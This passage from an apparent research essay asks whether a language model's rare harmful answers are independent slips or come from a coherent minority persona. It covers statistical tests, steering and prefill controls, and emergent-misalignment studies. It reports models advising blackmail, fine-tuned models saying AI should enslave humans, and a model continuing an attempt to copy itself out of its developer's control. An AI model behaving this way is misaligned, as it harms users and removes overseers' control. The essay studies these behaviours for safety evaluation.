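Two peaks could also reflect something trivial, such as two common ways of starting an explanation. The next step is to ask about an unrelated offence, such as plagiarism, and resample the answer in each conversation. If the clusters correspond to personas, the model should report plagiarism more often in conversations from the strict cluster.

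The researcher also needs to know whether the clusters predict these answers better than the text does. In principle they can't, because the model computes its activations from the text. In practice, the researcher can compare the clusters' predictions with those of a probe that uses another model's encoding of the same text, as Gilg and colleagues did. If that probe predicts the answers equally well, the conversations may still express different personas, but the activations add no evidence beyond the wording.

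Finally, the researcher can steer the model towards strictness while it writes its explanation, and then ask several unrelated questions. Fitting latent classes to the answers would show whether steering changes the classes' weights or their answer probabilities. In some conversations, the researcher should stop steering after the explanation and have the model recompute its activations from the text alone. If later answers are still stricter than those given without steering, the text of the explanation must be making them stricter.

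## Whether rare choices come from a coherent minority persona

When users ask about a colleague who pads expense claims, a model might give sensible advice in 99% of conversations and tell the user to blackmail the colleague in the other 1%. The rare answer could be a slip that the usual persona makes once in a hundred times, regardless of what else it says. Or it could come from a ruthless persona that appears in 1% of conversations and would also give harmful advice about a difficult tenant or a rival's passwords.

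As with a 70/30 split, answers to this one question can't separate the two explanations. But the two explanations differ more in practice for rare answers, and telling them apart takes more data.

### What 1% means over 100 choices

Suppose a conversation contains 100 choices, as it might when a model works on a long task, and the model takes a harmful option 1% of the time on average. If the harmful choices are independent, the chance that a conversation contains at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If they all come from a ruthless persona that appears in 1% of conversations, the chance is 1%, but every choice in those conversations is harmful.

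| | Independent slips | Ruthless persona in 1% of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of harmful choices | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 63% | 1% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 are harmful | 10⁻²⁰⁰ | 1% |

Whether independent slips or the persona is worse depends on the task. If one bad choice does the damage, such as deleting the only backup, slips are far more dangerous. If the harm takes five particular steps, as a fraud might, independent slips would result in all five once in ten billion attempts, and the persona would take all five once in a hundred. The persona is also easier to catch. A reviewer who checks ten of the 100 choices will notice it whenever it appears, but will miss nine out of ten slips.

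Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a general form of the 63% calculation. If query i produces a behaviour with probability pᵢ, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

Their formula assumes one sampled answer per query, so it holds whether the behaviour comes from slips or from a persona. They also forecast the highest pᵢ in a large set of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest pᵢ among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. These methods don't extend to 100 choices in one conversation, because the result then depends on how the choices are related.

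One of their measurements is closer to the question of personas. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants with various jobs and personalities. For each one, they calculated the lowest probability of a misaligned choice across ten questions on the same theme, such as seeking power. A high minimum would mean the prompt tends to produce misaligned choices on all ten questions, as a coherent character would. But this measurement compares different prompts rather than repeated runs of one prompt.

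### Counting double occurrences

A model might give harmful answers to two unrelated questions 1% of the time each. If these slips are independent, it gives both harmful answers in the same conversation 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000 conversations. If they come from a fully consistent minority persona, it gives both in one conversation out of 100.

| Explanation | Doubles expected in 10,000 conversations | In 200 | Chance of a second harmful answer after a first |
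|---|---|---|---|
| Independent slips | 1 | 0.02 | 1% |
| Persona in 10% of conversations, harmful 10% of the time | 10 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Persona in 2% of conversations, harmful half the time | 50 | 1 | 50% |
| Persona in 1% of conversations, always harmful | 100 | 2 | 100% |

With 10,000 conversations, the difference between the first and last rows is obvious. With 200, even the fully consistent persona has a 13% chance of never appearing, so finding no doubles is only weak evidence against it.

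Asking more questions helps, but it also creates more coincidences. Twenty-four questions form 276 pairs, so across 200 conversations, independent slips would produce five or six pairs in which both answers are harmful. Counting the harmful answers in each conversation is therefore better. Independent slips would give four or more out of 24 in only about one conversation in 11,000, while a fully consistent persona would give all 24.

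### Continuing from a rare first answer

Most of those 10,000 conversations are wasted, because the first answer is ordinary and the second almost always is too. A researcher can instead ask the first question 10,000 times, then continue only the 100 or so conversations with a harmful answer and 100 ordinary ones for comparison. With 20 further questions per conversation, this takes about 14,000 answers instead of 210,000.

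Twenty harmful first answers can be enough to tell independent slips from a persona that is often harmful. The researcher asks one more question after each. With independent slips, the chance of two or more harmful second answers is less than 2%, whereas a persona that is harmful half the time would give about ten.

The method works because the probability of several harmful answers is the product of each answer's probability given those before it. For independent slips, each of these probabilities is 1%, but for a consistent persona only the first is small. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to prompts in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They start with random prompts, keep the ones that lead to the most extreme outputs, search for more prompts near those, and repeat. Multiplying the shares kept at each stage gives the probability of the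 most extreme behaviour, in some cases after only 200 evaluations. They studied overlong and repetitive answers, and always took the model's most probable token, so all the randomness came from the prompts.

If the prompt is fixed and each answer is a single letter, the researcher can skip the search and insert the harmful letter, as Armstrong did with "Yes" and "No".

Written answers differ from one another, and rare ones take time to collect. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a shortcut for models with public weights. They steered a model so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by

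P(answer from the original model) / P(answer from the steered model)

An answer that steering makes 200 times as likely gets a weight of 1/200. With 500 samples, Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. A researcher could generate first answers this way, turn the steering off, and ask the second question. Without the weights, the results would describe answers typical of the steered model. Angell and colleagues tested only single questions, but they give a formula for longer conversations as a next step.

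A high rate of harmful second answers still has two explanations. The ruthless persona may have been present before the first answer, or the first answer may have brought it out. The second possibility is much worse over a long conversation. If each choice has a 1% chance of being harmful, and one harmful choice makes every later choice harmful, 63% of 100-choice conversations will include a harmful choice, and the average across all conversations will be 37 harmful choices.

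Either explanation predicts two harmful answers in about 100 of 10,000 conversations. In a mixture, an ordinary first answer rules out the ruthless persona, so the second answer is never harmful. If the first harmful answer is instead a random slip that causes the second, 1% of the answers that follow an ordinary one are also harmful.

When the model reasons in writing before answering, or when prompts vary, the researcher also needs to insert harmful answers as a control. If another harmful answer follows the inserted ones about as often as it follows the model's own, the first harmful answer is enough to cause the run.

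This comparison is necessary because earlier text alone can produce a run of harmful answers. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues prompted models from four families with examples of one narrow kind of bad behaviour, and the models then gave misaligned answers to harmless, unrelated questions. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight pieces of reckless financial or sports advice. The rate of misaligned answers stayed below 1% when the advice appeared as documents, but was 30 to 32 percentage points higher when it appeared as earlier replies in a pattern to continue. Several other models showed no such gap, so the control has to be run on the model being studied.

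The inserted answer should look like the model's own turn, and ideally come from another run of the same model, because the control will underestimate the effect of a real slip if the model recognises the insertion as foreign. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) examines whether models can tell an inserted history from their own. It cites an analysis by Anthropic in which Claude Opus 4 generally continued an attempt to copy itself out of its developer's control once it believed it had begun one.

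### False signs of a rare persona

At a rate of 1%, small faults in an experiment can outnumber the answers of interest.

| Fault | How it can look like a persona | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing errors | Software misreads an unusual format that the model keeps for a whole conversation | Read every rare answer, and count unreadable ones separately |
| Label bias | In a few conversations the model answers "B" throughout, and B is always the harmful option | Assign the labels at random for each question |
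| One odd prompt variant | One wording in 100 always brings out the harmful answer | Tabulate results by wording, then repeat the test within one wording |
| Picking striking transcripts | A few conversations contain several slips by chance | Fix the counting rule in advance, and compare with answers shuffled between conversations |

Errors by an AI grader are similar to parsing errors. When Liu and colleagues checked their grader against human labels, it missed 15% of misaligned answers and wrongly flagged 1.1% of the others. If 100 of 10,000 answers were misaligned, a grader with those error rates would correctly flag 85 and wrongly flag about 109. Scattered mistakes would make a real persona look less consistent. If a particular style triggered the mistakes, they could instead make a persona appear where there is none. Wang and colleagues guarded against this by reading a sample of high-scoring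 answers from every model they called misaligned.

Rewording a prompt can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests without any attempt at trickery. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance that Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, would give a harmful answer rose from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

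Relying on individual transcripts as evidence of a minority persona is probably the most tempting mistake. If each choice independently had a 1% chance of being harmful, about 34 of 10,000 conversations with 100 choices each would contain five or more harmful choices. Any of them would look alarming if a researcher published it alone.

### Emergent misalignment

The best-known candidate for a minority persona comes from models that have been fine-tuned, or trained further, on a narrow task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose solutions contained security flaws. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. Betley and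 colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% for GPT-4.1, and *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports 6% for Qwen-Coder-32B. Many answers were therefore still ordinary after the same kind of training. The malicious answers might come from a malicious persona that appears in some conversations, or from one damaged persona that sometimes says malicious things.

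At these rates, the counting test would need few conversations. If a model gives misaligned answers to each of two questions 20% of the time, both answers should be misaligned in about 8 of 200 conversations if the slips are independent, and in about 40 if they come from a fully consistent persona. The prompt must stay the same, though. Betley and colleagues found more misaligned answers when the model had to reply in a code format, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that several coding-related openings had this effect on GPT-4o. It also warns that averages can hide failures on particular questions.

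#### Coherent and inverted patterns

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, tested whether misaligned models also describe themselves as misaligned. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B separately on six kinds of bad data and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. They also had each version choose whether it more closely resembled a description of an aligned AI or one of a misaligned AI. In another test, they showed it one of its own answers beside an invented alternative and asked which it was more likely to give.

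| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in at least one of ten runs | Chose the misaligned description | Recognised its own harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, extreme sports, bad medicine | 87–93% | 96–100% | 88–99% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 14% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% | Mostly rejected them |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% | Mostly rejected them |

The first three models are called coherent and the other three inverted. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same split, though less sharply. The coherent models also tended to disown their own harmless answers, choosing them at or below chance. In these models, the misaligned persona seems to be the usual one rather than a minority.

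A minority persona could also produce the inverted pattern, which Weckauff and colleagues take as evidence against a single, coherent malicious persona. Each task ran separately, so the persona that wrote a harmful answer may not be the one that later judged it. If 10% of conversations express a malicious persona and the rest an ordinary one, the ordinary persona will usually answer when the model is asked to describe itself, and it will reject harmful answers it would not have given.

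Reporting only majority choices makes this possibility harder to rule out. Weckauff and colleagues asked about each pair of descriptions ten times and, according to their appendix, reported the majority choice. A malicious persona that appeared in 10% of conversations and always described itself accurately would give six or more of the ten answers for only about one pair in 7,000, so it would almost certainly not show up in their 150 pairs.

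The insecure-code model fits this account fairly well. If every question had a 10% chance of a harmful answer on each run, 65% of the questions would get at least one harmful answer in ten runs, which is what the researchers found. The security model fits less well. For 97% of questions to get at least one harmful answer, the average rate of harmful answers must be at least 30% per run. A self-aware persona present in 30% of conversations should have won the vote on about seven pairs, but it won none.

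On a scale from 0 to 1, the inverted models' ratings of their own misalignment averaged 0.28 to 0.41, compared with 0.04 before fine-tuning. Such an average could come from moderate ratings in every conversation or from extreme ratings in a third of them. The researchers collected 500 answers in each format, so the spread of those answers could show which pattern occurred.

The paper's explanation is that some training data strengthens harmful traits without changing the traits behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis of activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly at right angles in every model. A single persona with an inaccurate view of itself would also fit that finding, and so far the data don't favour either explanation.

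#### Less stable roles

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) provides more direct evidence of added randomness. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct and consistent. They had four models, including GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B, play 100 roles, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. In each role, each model rated 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, repeating every rating ten times.

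Costa and Vicente measured repeatability as the inverse of the average standard deviation across the ten ratings. After training on insecure code, it fell by 75% on average, so ratings varied about four times as much. But it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss seems to come from fine-tuning on code in general rather than from the harmful content of the insecure code.

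The size of the changes in ratings differed more clearly. Ratings that varied at all mostly moved by one point after secure training, but often by two or more after insecure training. In GPT-4o, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of 3,000 combinations of role and statement after insecure training, compared with 2 after secure training and none before any training on code. The insecurely trained model still followed instructions, since it answered all 300 questions in a simple lookup task correctly.

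Jumps from one end of the scale to the other look more like a change of character than mild uncertainty. The model may adopt another persona instead of the prompted role in some runs, or it may represent the role poorly and switch between extremes. Each rating came from a separate request, so we can't tell whether jumps on different statements are correlated.

The experiment also can't show whether a 1% persona exists, because Costa and Vicente used a temperature of 0.1, and a rating with a 1% chance at temperature 1 would almost never appear at that setting. If a model chooses between two ratings and gives one of them in a tenth of runs at temperature 0.1, that rating's probability at temperature 1 is about 44%, so the jumps must come from near ties.

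#### Runs of misaligned answers

Data on whole conversations are scarce. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) analyses conversations in which people tried to make a model misbehave. Misaligned episodes lasted about two turns on average, and the good behaviour that followed lasted three or four. If each turn were independent, good spells of that length would mean misaligned episodes lasted only about 1.4 turns. Misalignment therefore persisted somewhat from turn to turn, but this could be because people repeated attacks that had just worked. Two turns is also far too short for a persona that lasts a whole conversation. As far as the analysis shows, these models had not undergone harmful fine-tuning, so the result may not apply to emergent misalignment.

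Emergent misalignment may be less stable than the first reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good training examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately, but differences in training answer length largely explained this. When the researchers equalized the lengths, the models went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. A test for a minority persona should therefore use several separately trained copies of a model.

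For each copy, a researcher could ask one fixed question and keep the conversations with misaligned answers, plus an equal number with ordinary ones. The researcher could then ask several unrelated questions in both groups, and finally ask the model which of the two descriptions of an AI fits it. If an inverted model contains a malicious minority persona that describes itself accurately, the model should choose the misaligned description much more often in the conversations that began with a misaligned answer. If it keeps calling itself aligned after a run of harmful answers, the better explanation is either one persona with an inaccurate view of itself or a malicious persona that misdescribes itself.
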